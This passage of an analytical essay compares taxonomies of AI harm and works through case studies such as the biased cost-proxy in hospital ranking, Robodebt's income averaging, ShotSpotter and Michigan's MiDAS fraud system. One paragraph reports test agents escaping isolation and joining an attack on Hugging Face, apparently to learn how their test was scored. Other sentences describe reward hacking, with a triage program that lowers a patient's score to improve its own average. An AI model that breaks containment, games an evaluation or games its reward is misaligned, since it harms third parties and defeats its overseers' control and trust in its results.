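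However, Raji and colleagues exclude what they call "meta" failures, in which infrastructure or surroundings caused harm through the software. This is odd given the earlier paper's call for a wider view. The exclusion is also not entirely consistent, because their discussion of missing safety features includes Uber's safety culture, which is a property of the company.

### Mechanisms of harm

The fourth revision came from the Georgetown centre CSET. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) draws on more than 200 incidents that CSET had already annotated from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from press reports. For each incident, researchers looked for a "chain of harm", the series of events between deploying the system and the harm, and they required a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. Hoffmann derived six mechanisms from recurring patterns in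 these chains.

| | Mechanism | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Harm by design | The developer builds a system to do harm |
| | Misuse | A user turns a system to harm against the developer's intentions |
| | Attack | A cyberattack makes a system behave harmfully |
| Unintentional | AI failure | The system makes errors, malfunctions or gives biased results |
| | Failure of human oversight | The people working with the system do not catch or overrule its errors |
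| | Integration harm | The system works as intended but does harm in the setting where someone has placed it |

CSET had not chosen the first incidents at random, and the database had grown by more than half since 2023. Hoffmann therefore sorted a new random sample of 200 incidents to check that the mechanisms still applied. An incident can involve several mechanisms. The benefits office case, in which a family was evicted, would count as AI failure because the model flagged a correct claim, and probably also as integration harm because the software stopped payments as the manager had ordered.

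The manager's case is also hard to classify as intentional or unintentional harm. She knew that households would go without money, but she didn't want any of them to lose a home. Hoffmann acknowledges that intention is a matter of degree, with negligence and recklessness somewhere in between. Since outsiders can rarely tell what a company knew, she treats doubtful cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. This rule is workable, but it probably makes the accident count too high.

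### How the schemes correspond

The last two columns of this table involve some judgement, because those schemes do not use the 2016 names.

| 2016 problem | Challen and colleagues | Raji and Dobbe | Raji and colleagues | Hoffmann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Negative side effects; insensitivity to impact is related | Kept; case: Netflix Prize | Design failures, in part | Integration harm |
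| Reward hacking | Reward hacking | Not tested | None; closest to the poor proxies under impossible tasks | None |
| Scalable oversight | Unscalable oversight | Kept; case: Watson | None; partly impossible tasks, where good data are out of reach | Failure of human oversight, in part |
| Safe exploration | Unsafe exploration | Kept; cases: Uber, Tesla | Missing safety features, in part | None |
| Distributional shift | Distributional shift; also unsafe failure mode and outmoded practice | Not tested | Robustness issues; some unanticipated interactions | AI failure |
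| *No 2016 counterpart* | Black-box decisions; automation complacency; self-fulfilling prediction | Mistakes in implementation; harm done in building a system; neglect of affected people | Conceptually impossible tasks; implementation failures; attacks; communication failures | Harm by design; misuse; attack |

Distributional shift has the clearest counterparts among real failures, because outsiders can easily recognise when a system works in one hospital and fails in the next, even if they don't use that term.

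Neither scheme built from press records has a separate heading for reward hacking. This may be because it was rare in deployed products, few of which learned from rewards. It is also hard to recognise without knowing the system's objective and comparing it with what the system did. A reporter can see that a patient waited too long without knowing that the triage program had lowered the patient's score to improve its own average. The records would therefore contain few examples even if reward hacking were common.

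Most entries in the bottom row concern people who overstated what the software could do, trusted it too much or attacked it. The main exception is implementation failures, for which Raji and colleagues added a category missing from the 2016 list.

### What the chosen cases can prove

Raji and Dobbe looked for cases that fitted the definitions. A hand-picked case can show that a definition misses something, as the Tesla crash does well, but not how often. Yet they suggest, from four cases, that such failures are "hardly ever attributed to a technological malfunction". This is doubtful even for one of the four, the Uber crash, because the NTSB found that the software could not classify the pedestrian or predict her path.

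Raji and colleagues worked from many more cases, but they kept only those in which the technology had failed. Their 283 cases are good evidence of how many ways a product can fail, but cannot be used to estimate what share of all harm comes from products that fail, because the filter removed more than 500 other cases. Raji and colleagues also illustrated the categories with well-known examples from the press and academic literature, which tend to be the clearest and worst.

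Hoffmann has the best method of the four because she checked her categories against a random sample, but the check was not very demanding. Her "AI failure" category covers errors, malfunctions, bias and declining performance, so almost any technical fault fits. A category this broad makes it easier for outsiders to sort incidents, but it combines faults that need different remedies, such as a wrong objective and an unfamiliar input, which the 2016 list separates. Her sample also comes from a database that depends on journalists. She expects it to overrepresent attention-grabbing incidents and suspects that it underrepresents integration harm.

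She also concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with how capable a model is. Her evidence is that many incidents involve simple, single-purpose systems. This shows that simple systems do harm, but measuring the correlation also requires knowing how many systems of each kind are in use. If 1,000 simple systems cause 50 incidents and ten powerful ones cause five, most incidents involve simple systems even though each powerful system is ten times as likely to cause one.

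### Technical and sociotechnical framing

One objection to all these revisions is that the 2016 list was a research agenda and wasn't meant to explain every accident. A better way to detect unfamiliar inputs is useful even if it doesn't address how Uber was managed. On this view, other experts should list the missing causes separately.

Raji and Dobbe reply that researchers who leave people out will also get the technical work wrong. An engineer who assumes an alert driver will consider a working brake pedal a safety mechanism. On the road, that mechanism also includes the driver, who has learned over 37 minutes of Autopilot to stop watching. Hoffmann argues, more practically, that purely technical measures will do little about failures of oversight and integration harm, so a government that relies on them won't prevent those accidents.

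The reply works better for some of the five problems than for others. Scalable oversight is about people's time and judgement, so it would be strange to study it without studying the people. Distributional shift is easier to study separately from them. A program that recognises an unfamiliar scan and declines to make a prediction is safer in almost any hospital, although someone still has to look at the scan afterwards.

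The Uber crash also suggests that the two sides need not disagree about causes. The NTSB thought an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the woman or lessen the impact, and Uber thought better software would have braked in time. If both are right, either remedy would probably have saved her. Calling the crash technical or sociotechnical then does little to explain it, and mainly shows which remedy the person classifying it has in mind.

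### Were fears of capable systems premature?

In 2022 Raji and colleagues called the worry that people might lose control of very intelligent systems "extremely premature". They reasoned that fearing a badly chosen goal means assuming that developers can make a system carry out any goal they clearly state. Yet Raji and colleagues had recorded many systems that failed at much simpler tasks.

Many AI products on sale in 2022 often failed to do what their developers asked. These failures don't make worry about loss of control premature, because a system can be capable without being obedient. A cleaning robot that pours bleach down the drain, for example, may be good at earning reward but bad at cleaning. When developers can't make a system do what they ask, they are in more danger if it is capable.

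The word "premature" is now out of date. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 agents which OpenAI was testing had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the test was scored. This loss of control was temporary, and it doesn't show how likely a permanent one is. The attack also fits the 2022 scheme rather well as a case of missing or inadequate safety features, because the isolation that should have contained the agents failed. Raji and colleagues could still reply that talk of powerful AI draws attention away from faulty products, such as bad formulas that cause people to lose benefits. The attack doesn't refute that argument, which is similar to their earlier complaint about the misuse of language models, a threat they accepted as credible.

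### Two fields that rarely meet

Two research communities, usually called AI safety and AI ethics, are behind this dispute. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, about half from each community. The ethics papers came from the two main conferences on the subject, and the safety papers came from an existing collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored the papers from 1 to 4 on engagement (how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions) and integration (how far it combines the two fields' ideas). Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high. The model could not score 19 of the papers.

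| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Low engagement** | Disengagement: 3,373 papers | Compartmentalised coexistence: 72 |
| **High engagement** | Radical confrontation: 32 | Critical bridging: 59 |

95.4 per cent of the papers do not engage with the other field in any depth. Confrontation is more than four times as common in ethics papers as in safety papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite the 2022 argument about loss of control as an example.

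The headline figure probably overstates the divide. The researchers describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but the scores only measure whether a paper discusses them. AI ethics may be irrelevant to a paper on noisy sensors. The scoring is also somewhat uncertain. When the researchers rated 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was modest. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 only after they had read the model's reasons for the disputed scores and changed some of their own, so the final figures are not an independent check.

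In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's comparison of topics, unsafe exploration appears almost only in safety papers, while the lack of any way to challenge an automated decision appears almost only in ethics papers. Both fields study distributional shift, but safety researchers ask how much performance falls and ethics researchers ask whether the results remain fair. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose joint work on shared problems, including studies of how one field's safeguards affect the other's concerns. For example, methods that reduce toxic language in a model can also bias it against marginalised groups.

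None of the 59 bridging papers address robustness and resistance to attack, though about a fifth of the disengaged papers do. Arnold and Toner's hypothetical skin-cancer app, which misses cancers on dark skin, needs both safety and ethics research. A safety researcher would test whether it recognises unfamiliar images, and an ethics researcher would ask whose skin the developer had left out of the training data.

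## Wrong targets and ignored side effects

Even a system with complete training data and faultless code can do harm, if its designer gave it the wrong target.

The wrong target is usually a proxy that was already in a database. A sensible person might choose it because it matches what the organisation cares about in most cases, but it doesn't match for some group of people. A clerk with a bad rule of thumb makes a few mistakes a week and may notice the pattern, whereas software applies the rule to everyone, so the whole group gets the same wrong result.

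Ranking people by the proxy makes the error worse. Suppose a hospital has extra nurses for the 3 per cent of patients who need them most, and ranks patients by what their care costs. One patient has four chronic illnesses, and his doctors spend $2,000 a year on each, for a total of $8,000. Another patient lives far from the clinic, and her doctors spend only $1,600 a year on each illness, so she would need five illnesses to rank as high. Most patients at the top of the list are both ill and have good access to treatment, while some of the sickest patients are further down.

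### Cost as a stand-in for illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined records from a large American hospital that was using commercial software to rank its patients this way. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

The program used one year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race, to predict the total cost of the patient's care in the next year. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost for a scheme that offered dedicated nurses and extra appointments. It also asked doctors to consider enrolling anyone above the 55th percentile. The researchers had the program's inputs, objective and scores, along with the patients' later health, whereas outsiders who study commercial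 software usually see only its results. The study compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

As a forecast of cost, the program treated both groups alike. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. If E stands for an average, then at any given score

E[cost | score, Black] ≈ E[cost | score, White]

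but

E[illness | score, Black] > E[illness | score, White]

At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Their scores could be equal despite this difference in health because the score predicted costs, and a Black patient generated $1,801 a year less in costs than a White patient with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot explain the cost gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

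The program would have passed an audit that tested it only against its own objective. Leaving race out of the inputs did not help, because the fault was in what the program predicted. According to Kroll and colleagues, the developers were explicitly concerned about bias but did not see that their choice of proxy had hidden it.

### Changing the label

A model's *label* is the outcome it learns to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the label, and looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

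| Label | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three labels would have looked reasonable during planning, but the model trained on illness captures somewhat less of the future spending and more of the future illness, and it nearly doubles the proportion of Black patients.

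The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Changing only the label, to one that combined predicted health with predicted cost, reduced this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. This result is based on past records and does not show that any hospital's patients received better care.

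The study's best-known figure needs more caution. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the bias would raise the proportion of Black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They simulated this by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used illnesses recorded in the year that the program was meant to predict, and those records don't exist yet when a score is computed. The 26.7 per cent that their retrained model achieved is a better guide to what a hospital could expect.

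The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. It includes only diagnosed conditions, so it probably still understates the needs of people who see doctors less often. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) compared the same kinds of label using a different statistic. Among high-risk patients, the difference between Black and White patients was large with cost labels and disappeared with chronic-condition labels. Among lower-risk patients, it remained significant with every label.

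Doctors made most of the final enrolment decisions, but they corrected little of the error. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled, and would have made up 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

### Averaged income

Robodebt's proxy, a yearly income averaged over fortnights, was cruder, and the scheme did not rank anyone.

A simplified example shows how averaging produced false debts. A woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, which is A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. She then loses her job, claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully declares no income. Suppose the rules let a claimant earn A$150 a fortnight without penalty (the free area) and reduce the payment by 50 cents for every dollar above that (the taper). The software divides A$26,000 by 26 and assumes that she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight.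 It therefore calculates that the office overpaid her by

0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$425 a fortnight

425 × 13 = A$5,525

She owes nothing. The yearly total was correct, but her entitlement depended on dates that averaging removed. The cases of two other people with the same yearly income, each claiming for 13 fortnights, show why the method could look sound.

| Claimant, earning A$26,000 in the year | Earned per benefit fortnight | Declared | Debt by averaging | Debt owed |
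|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job, honest | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$0 | A$0 |
| Steady job, hid the income | A$1,000 | A$0 | A$5,525 | A$5,525 |
| Worked only before claiming, honest | A$0 | A$0 | A$5,525 | A$0 |

Averaging gives the right answer for anyone with a steady wage. But people who move in and out of work are the ones likely to claim benefits, and for them averaging cannot distinguish a claimant who hid her earnings from one who had none to declare.

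Under Robodebt, the claimant had to explain a discrepancy that could at least have been a reason to look for payslips. If she did not supply enough information, the department decided that she owed the money. It could then deduct the debt from later benefits, take her tax refund or recover money from her bank account. According to Beach (2026), the Federal Court judge who approved the latest settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Commonwealth unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each. It recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them.

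### What officials knew

The Royal Commission found that government lawyers had seen the problem before the scheme began. In passages that Beach quotes, it describes how lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised in late 2014 that the law required the department to consider a person's actual fortnightly income, so averaging might not be lawful. A policy adviser warned at the same time that debts calculated this way might be wrong. In February 2015 a briefing told ministers that the plan would need a change in the law, and the minister for social services agreed that officials should work on one. By 3 March, officials had written a cabinet proposal that left out both averaging and the legal risk. In it, they falsely stated that the department would not change how it assessed income.

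The proposal was part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly by matching income records. Savings were a second bad proxy, because they included money recovered from people who owed nothing. The scheme ran until November 2019, even though an administrative tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging as proof of a debt.

The courts have approved two compensation settlements. They approved the first, for about A$112 million, in June 2021, and Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* dates the payments to 2022. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class action sought to appeal against the first settlement on the basis of these documents, and the Commonwealth agreed to a new one. Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. The Commonwealth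 will pay up to A$548.5 million more, of which up to A$475 million is compensation and the rest is for lawyers and administration. Together, the two settlements could cost about A$660 million, more than the total of A$565 million that AIhub reported in 2023.

If the government took money from people for debts based entirely on averaging, they can accept a fixed A$1,750 or apply for an individual assessment, which may bring much more. The new settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a false debt materially contributed to the death. A calculation that subtracts wrongful debts from savings does not account for that kind of loss.

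### Missed cancers and needless biopsies

A system can have the right label and still have the wrong target, because of what Challen and colleagues call insensitivity to impact. Their remedy was to train medical software with the cost of both missed diagnoses and overdiagnosis. For a program that decides which moles a surgeon should remove for testing,

expected cost = P(missed cancer) × M + P(needless biopsy) × B

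where M is the harm done by missing a cancer instead of finding it, and B is the harm done by a needless biopsy. If the chance that a particular mole is malignant is p, then testing it is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × B, or

p > B ÷ (B + M)

A designer who maximises accuracy in effect treats a missed cancer and a needless biopsy as equally bad, so the program will recommend a biopsy only when cancer is more likely than not. If a missed cancer is 50 times as bad as a needless biopsy, the probability of cancer at which a biopsy is justified falls to 1 ÷ 51, or about 2 per cent.

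Suppose two programs each examine 1,000 moles, 20 of which are malignant.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers | 8 | 1 |
| Needless biopsies | 10 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 90.9% |
| Total cost, in needless biopsies, if M = 50 × B | 410 | 140 |

Program A is more accurate but much worse overall, which is clear even without knowing exactly how much worse a missed cancer is than a needless biopsy. Program B misses seven fewer cancers but leads to 80 more needless biopsies, so it is better whenever a missed cancer is more than about 11 times as bad as a needless biopsy.

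Developers sometimes set the weight of a missed case relative to a false alarm without meaning to. Challen and colleagues explain that developers may rebalance their data because models learn best from roughly equal numbers of ill and healthy cases, and that the resulting model will overdiagnose a rare disease unless they correct for it. If 2 per cent of moles are malignant and the developer raises this to half of the training set, a mole with a true risk of 2 per cent will get a score of about 50 per cent. With the usual cut-off at 50 per cent, the program then behaves as if a missed cancer were 49 times as bad as a needless biopsy, a ratio that may be reasonable but that no doctor chose.

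The formula also adds up harms to different people, so whoever assigns values to those harms has a lot of power. A benefits office that counts only its own losses will value the harm of a false accusation at close to zero. The threshold then falls to nearly zero, and under the formula the office should pursue anyone with the slightest chance of owing money. There is no record that Robodebt's managers used this formula, but a scheme that makes claimants disprove their debts creates much the same incentive.

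### Harm outside the objective

In the cases so far, the software gave the wrong answer about the person it was assessing. It can also give a useful answer but harm someone else, or harm the same person in a way its objective doesn't cover. These harms are the negative side effects in the 2016 list, and they make up much of what Hoffmann calls integration harm.

Starbucks used software to assign shifts according to how many customers it predicted each shop would have. To avoid wasting wages when shops were empty, the software moved workers to busy hours. Hoffmann reports that workers' schedules kept changing, often at short notice, and that their weekly hours varied dramatically. They could not plan childcare or predict their pay. The forecasts may have been excellent, and better ones might even have made things worse by letting the software change shifts to match customer numbers more closely.

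The company could bar shift changes with less than two weeks' notice, or add a penalty for each change, and accept that some baristas would sometimes be idle. But it would first have to notice that stable hours matter, and half an hour talking with any barista would probably have shown this. Hoffmann recommends impact assessments, in which a deployer consults the people affected before it commits to a system.

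ShotSpotter, which detects the sound of gunfire and alerts the police, harmed people who had no contact with it. Chicago's police department introduced it in 2016. Hoffmann cites a 2024 evaluation of the following six years, which found that the system led to about 70 dispatches a day, a twofold increase from before deployment. Officers answering these alerts could not answer other calls. As a result, the police were slower to send officers to 911 calls, the officers arrived later, and they were less likely to arrest the perpetrator.

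A little queueing theory explains why extra work can do so much damage. Suppose a district has one patrol car, calls arrive at random, and each call takes 20 minutes on average but varies a good deal. If the car is busy for a fraction u of the time, the standard formula for the average wait is

20 × u ÷ (1 − u) minutes

If a single police car is busy 60 per cent of the time, a caller waits 30 minutes. If alerts from a gunfire detector raise that to 80 per cent, the wait becomes 80 minutes, so a third more work nearly triples the wait. Real police forces have many cars and answer urgent calls first, which reduces the effect, but waits still rise steeply as spare capacity runs out. A city will miss this effect if it tests the detector only on how well it detects gunfire.

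Hoffmann's classification of the case assumes that the detectors worked as intended. If many of the alerts were false, part of the delay came from ordinary errors and belongs under AI failure. Whether Chicago needed better microphones or fewer dispatches depends on how many alerts were false, which the number of dispatches does not show.

### When a foreseen harm stops being an accident

A deployer could have foreseen all of these harms with some effort, and in Robodebt officials had been told of them in writing. If an accident is any unintended harm, it is hard to say when an organisation that expects a harm and goes ahead anyway intends it.

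Defining an accident simply as unforeseen harm is too strict. Kroll and colleagues argue that people in and around the organisations responsible for famous disasters usually knew the hazards beforehand and failed to act on them. Engineers had repeatedly warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in the cold, so this definition would exclude the Challenger disaster, along with many of the cases from which safety engineers have learned most.

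The Australian tort of misfeasance in public office, which the Robodebt claimants added to their case in 2026, sets a narrower test. As Beach sets it out, a public officer must know that an act is unlawful or be recklessly indifferent to whether it is. The officer must also intend the harm, know that it is likely, or be recklessly indifferent to the risk. Recklessness covers officials who suspect the truth and deliberately avoid finding out. Because the Commonwealth settled, no court ruled on what individual officials knew. Beach nevertheless wrote that the scheme's authors and promoters had acted in "contumelious disregard of individual rights", and that the lack of a legal basis had certainly become clear by 2017.

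Another useful question is whether the deployer would lose anything if the harm disappeared. Chicago's police gained nothing from slower responses to emergencies, so the delays were purely a side effect. The Starbucks case is less clear. Hoffmann thinks it unlikely that the company meant to cause hardship, which seems right, but it saved money partly by shifting the risk of slow business from the shop to the barista. The Australian government would have collected less money without the false debts.

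These considerations suggest that a harm stops being an accident when the deployer knows about it, or deliberately avoids knowing, and continues because it profits from the harm. By this standard Robodebt may have begun as an accident, though the warnings of 2014 make even that doubtful, and it was worse than an accident from 2017 at the latest. The benefits manager who let the software stop 350 correct payments a month is a harder case. She accepted the stopped payments for the sake of speed, so they were hardly accidental, but the eviction that followed was an accident.

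Under this standard, the same software running the same rule can produce accidents in one year and deliberate harm in the next. Anyone who compiles incidents should therefore record when the deployer learned of the harm. Studies of accidents should still include the later years, because the lesson about averaging income is the same.

### Penalties for dangerous doses

A designer who can name the harms in advance can try to prevent them by writing them into the objective. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They worked with the AI Clinician, a reinforcement-learning program that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for sepsis, a severe infection in which organs begin to fail. The program had learned from hospital records, with a reward if the patient was alive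 after 90 days and a negative reward if not.

That is a much better target than cost, but it comes late and does not identify reckless steps along the way. Clinical experts therefore helped the researchers define four hazards, two of underdosing and two of overdosing. The researchers then counted how often doctors in the records had taken each hazardous action when the situation arose.

| Patient's condition | Hazardous action | How often doctors did it |
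|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 54% |
| High blood pressure | Maximum vasopressor | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | No fluid | 54% |
| Normal blood pressure, much fluid already in the body | Maximum fluid | 37% |

They then retrained the program with 30 points subtracted from the reward whenever a hazardous action occurred, a penalty they chose by trial and error. Across 984,269 decision points, doctors had taken a hazardous action 21,489 times. The original program recommended one 20,079 times, and the retrained program 18,929 times.

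Festor and colleagues emphasise that the retrained program made 12 per cent fewer hazardous choices than the doctors. About half of that improvement existed before they added the penalties, which reduced the program's own hazardous recommendations by only 6 per cent. The penalties also lowered estimated performance only slightly. The retrained program scored 90, compared with 99.5 for the original and 0 for the doctors. Some of the drop is automatic because the new reward subtracts points that the old one did not.

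In the table, doctors do something "unsafe" in more than half of the cases, so either intensive care is very bad or the definition of a hazard includes many reasonable decisions. Festor and colleagues concede that it includes some. Doctors may have tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well, or who were dying and no longer receiving full treatment. They may also keep blood pressure high on purpose after certain brain haemorrhages. The list of hazards is therefore a proxy for danger, and a program that learns to avoid everything on it will sometimes withhold the right treatment.

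A penalty also doesn't stop the program from choosing a hazardous dose if it predicts a large enough gain in survival, which may be why so many hazardous recommendations remained. Forbidding those doses outright would eliminate them, but it would also rule out the high blood pressure that a patient with a brain haemorrhage may need. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their list of hazards is incomplete. For example, it omits giving a large amount of fluid quickly to someone with heart failure.

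All of this evidence comes from past records, and the researchers did not measure whether patients who received the "safe" doses did better. They called the original program a proof of concept that nobody should use as it stood. They wanted further checks on past data, then tests in working intensive care units and the judgement of bedside doctors, before hospitals adopted such a system widely.

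## Systems that could not do the task or were built wrongly

The program that ranked American patients by cost was good at predicting costs, but many other systems fail at the task itself. Raji and colleagues used recorded cases to build a scheme for classifying *functionality failures*, in which a system causes harm because it doesn't do what its owner deployed it to do. Five faults it describes are useful to know when buying or inspecting decision software, because each tends to leave different signs.

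| Fault | Sign before deployment | Sign after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | Nobody can supply past cases with known right answers | Repairs and retraining don't reduce the errors |
| Design error | The specification gives a wrong answer for some ordinary case worked by hand | The same kind of person gets the same wrong result every time |
| Coding error | The program and the specification disagree about a test case | Results jump when a new version goes live, although people's circumstances are the same |
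| Missing safety feature | Nobody can say what happens after a wrong output | Errors last for months because nobody can stop or reverse them |
| Overstated claim | The seller's test conditions differ from the buyer's | The system does much worse than the advertisement |

A design error can be obvious from the results if somebody is willing to doubt them. In 2015 the testing company ETS used voice recognition to find foreign students who had sent someone else to take their English exam in Britain. It classified 58 per cent of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39 per cent as questionable, so only 3 per cent were not under suspicion. The Home Office started cancelling visas even though it could not check this evidence itself. Experts on the two sides later estimated the error rate at between 1 and 30 per cent. Of 12,500 people who appealed, 3,600 won, though only some of them did so by disproving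 the allegation of cheating.

Safety features matter most where engineers can't remove a fault completely. Nest Labs sold a smoke and carbon monoxide detector that its owner could silence by waving, then found that other movements could silence it too. No sensor recognises a wave perfectly, so the detector needed a second safeguard against being silenced by accident, which it lacked. The company recalled it in 2014.

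*Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) describes a formula that Idaho introduced in 2011 to set care budgets for people with developmental disabilities. The state threw out two-thirds of its records because of errors and built the formula from the rest. It knew the formula needed new cost data every year but did not supply any. An appeal is usually the second safeguard in a benefits office, but according to the lawyer who sued on behalf of more than 4,000 people, officials who heard appeals said they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the result.

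Overstated claims about a system often concern its settings. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's face recognition software on members of Congress at its default confidence setting, and the software wrongly matched 28 of them with police mugshots. Amazon replied that police should require 95 or 99 per cent confidence. Raji and colleagues found that Amazon's sales material had used 80 or 85 per cent, and at least one police customer said it did not know it should change the default.

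### Why most accusations can be wrong

Like the benefits office's model, a fraud screen can test well but flag mostly innocent people, because fraud is rare. Suppose an office receives 100,000 claims, 1 per cent of them fraudulent. Its screen flags 90 per cent of fraudulent claims (its *sensitivity*) and passes 95 per cent of honest ones (its *specificity*).

fraudulent claims flagged: 1,000 × 0.90 = 900

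honest claims flagged: 99,000 × 0.05 = 4,950

share of flagged claims that are fraudulent: 900 ÷ 5,850 ≈ 15 per cent

The screen is wrong about only one honest claimant in 20, but there are 99 honest claimants for every dishonest one. If p is the proportion of claims that are fraudulent (the *base rate*, or prevalence), s the sensitivity and c the specificity, the share of flagged people who are guilty is

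p × s ÷ [p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − c)]

With the same screen and 100,000 claims, the share changes a great deal with prevalence.

| Fraudulent claims | Guilty people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15.4% |
| 5% | 4,500 | 4,750 | 48.6% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 66.7% |
| 20% | 18,000 | 4,000 | 81.8% |

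If a supplier demonstrates the screen on a file in which half the claims are fraudulent, about 95 per cent of the claims it flags will be fraudulent. On the buyer's own claims, of which 1 per cent are fraudulent, that share falls to about 15 per cent. Raising it to 90 per cent would require a specificity of about 99.9 per cent.

Checking flagged claims a second time helps if the second check makes different mistakes. A check with the same sensitivity and specificity but independent errors would leave about 810 guilty and 248 innocent people flagged, raising the share who are guilty to 77 per cent. If the second check uses the same faulty wage record as the first, it will mostly repeat the first result.

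### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan used a screen of this kind to accuse people of fraud automatically. Its unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and auditors thought it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. The agency therefore hired contractors to build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. From October 2013 to August 2015, MiDAS identified suspected fraud and in most cases also issued the fraud finding. It also searched claims from the previous six years, which included the recession.

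The state later reviewed these findings in stages. *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (Michigan Building Trades, 2017) gives the counts for the first stage, and *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the final counts.

| Review | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
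|---|---|---|
| First stage, 2016: decided by computer | 22,427 | 93% |
| Final, 2017: decided by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final, 2017: computer referred the case to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Final, 2017: all | 62,784 | 70% |

The final figures are better than the 93 per cent, the only figure most accounts of MiDAS quote, because they cover the whole period. However, they leave out 4,955 cases that people had already settled by appealing. All of these percentages are shares of accusations, so they don't show how often MiDAS was wrong about claims in general.

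The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency first estimated that it had accused about 40,000 people, rightly or wrongly, and its final count was 49,910. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, gives the early estimate as the number of people MiDAS wrongly accused. The agency reversed about 44,000 findings, but some people had more than one, so that figure is not a count of people.

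Rare fraud could by itself produce an error rate this high. If four claims in 1,000 were fraudulent, 93 per cent of the people flagged by the invented screen would be innocent. But Michigan also had a bad rule, which averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had used this rule in 72 per cent of the 6,872 findings it had reversed so far that year, all from cases with some staff involvement.

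The system made the same error as Robodebt, but averaged income over 13 weeks instead of a year. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the method. Staff had evidently relied on the same averages as the computer, so their involvement was not an independent check.

MiDAS also could not have identified fraud from the data it had, because fraud requires intent and a wage record shows only what an employer paid. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to cheat. The agency had an interest in saying so, and after averaging people's wages, it often had no weekly figures to prove that they had been overpaid at all. But if its account is right, MiDAS labeled thousands of ordinary errors as fraud.

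The finding of intent made the debts so large. InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* reports that many of the accused faced a penalty of 400 per cent, which would turn a $2,000 overpayment into a $10,000 debt. Bridge Michigan described a worker who denied any fraud. The agency had taken more than $14,000 from his pay and said he still owed nearly $70,000, most of it penalty. Carr reports that others lost homes and cars, went bankrupt or could no longer pass a credit check. When their lawyers asked for the evidence of fraud, neither the agency nor the state could produce any.

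Many people also missed the chance to appeal. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given the accused proper notice, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

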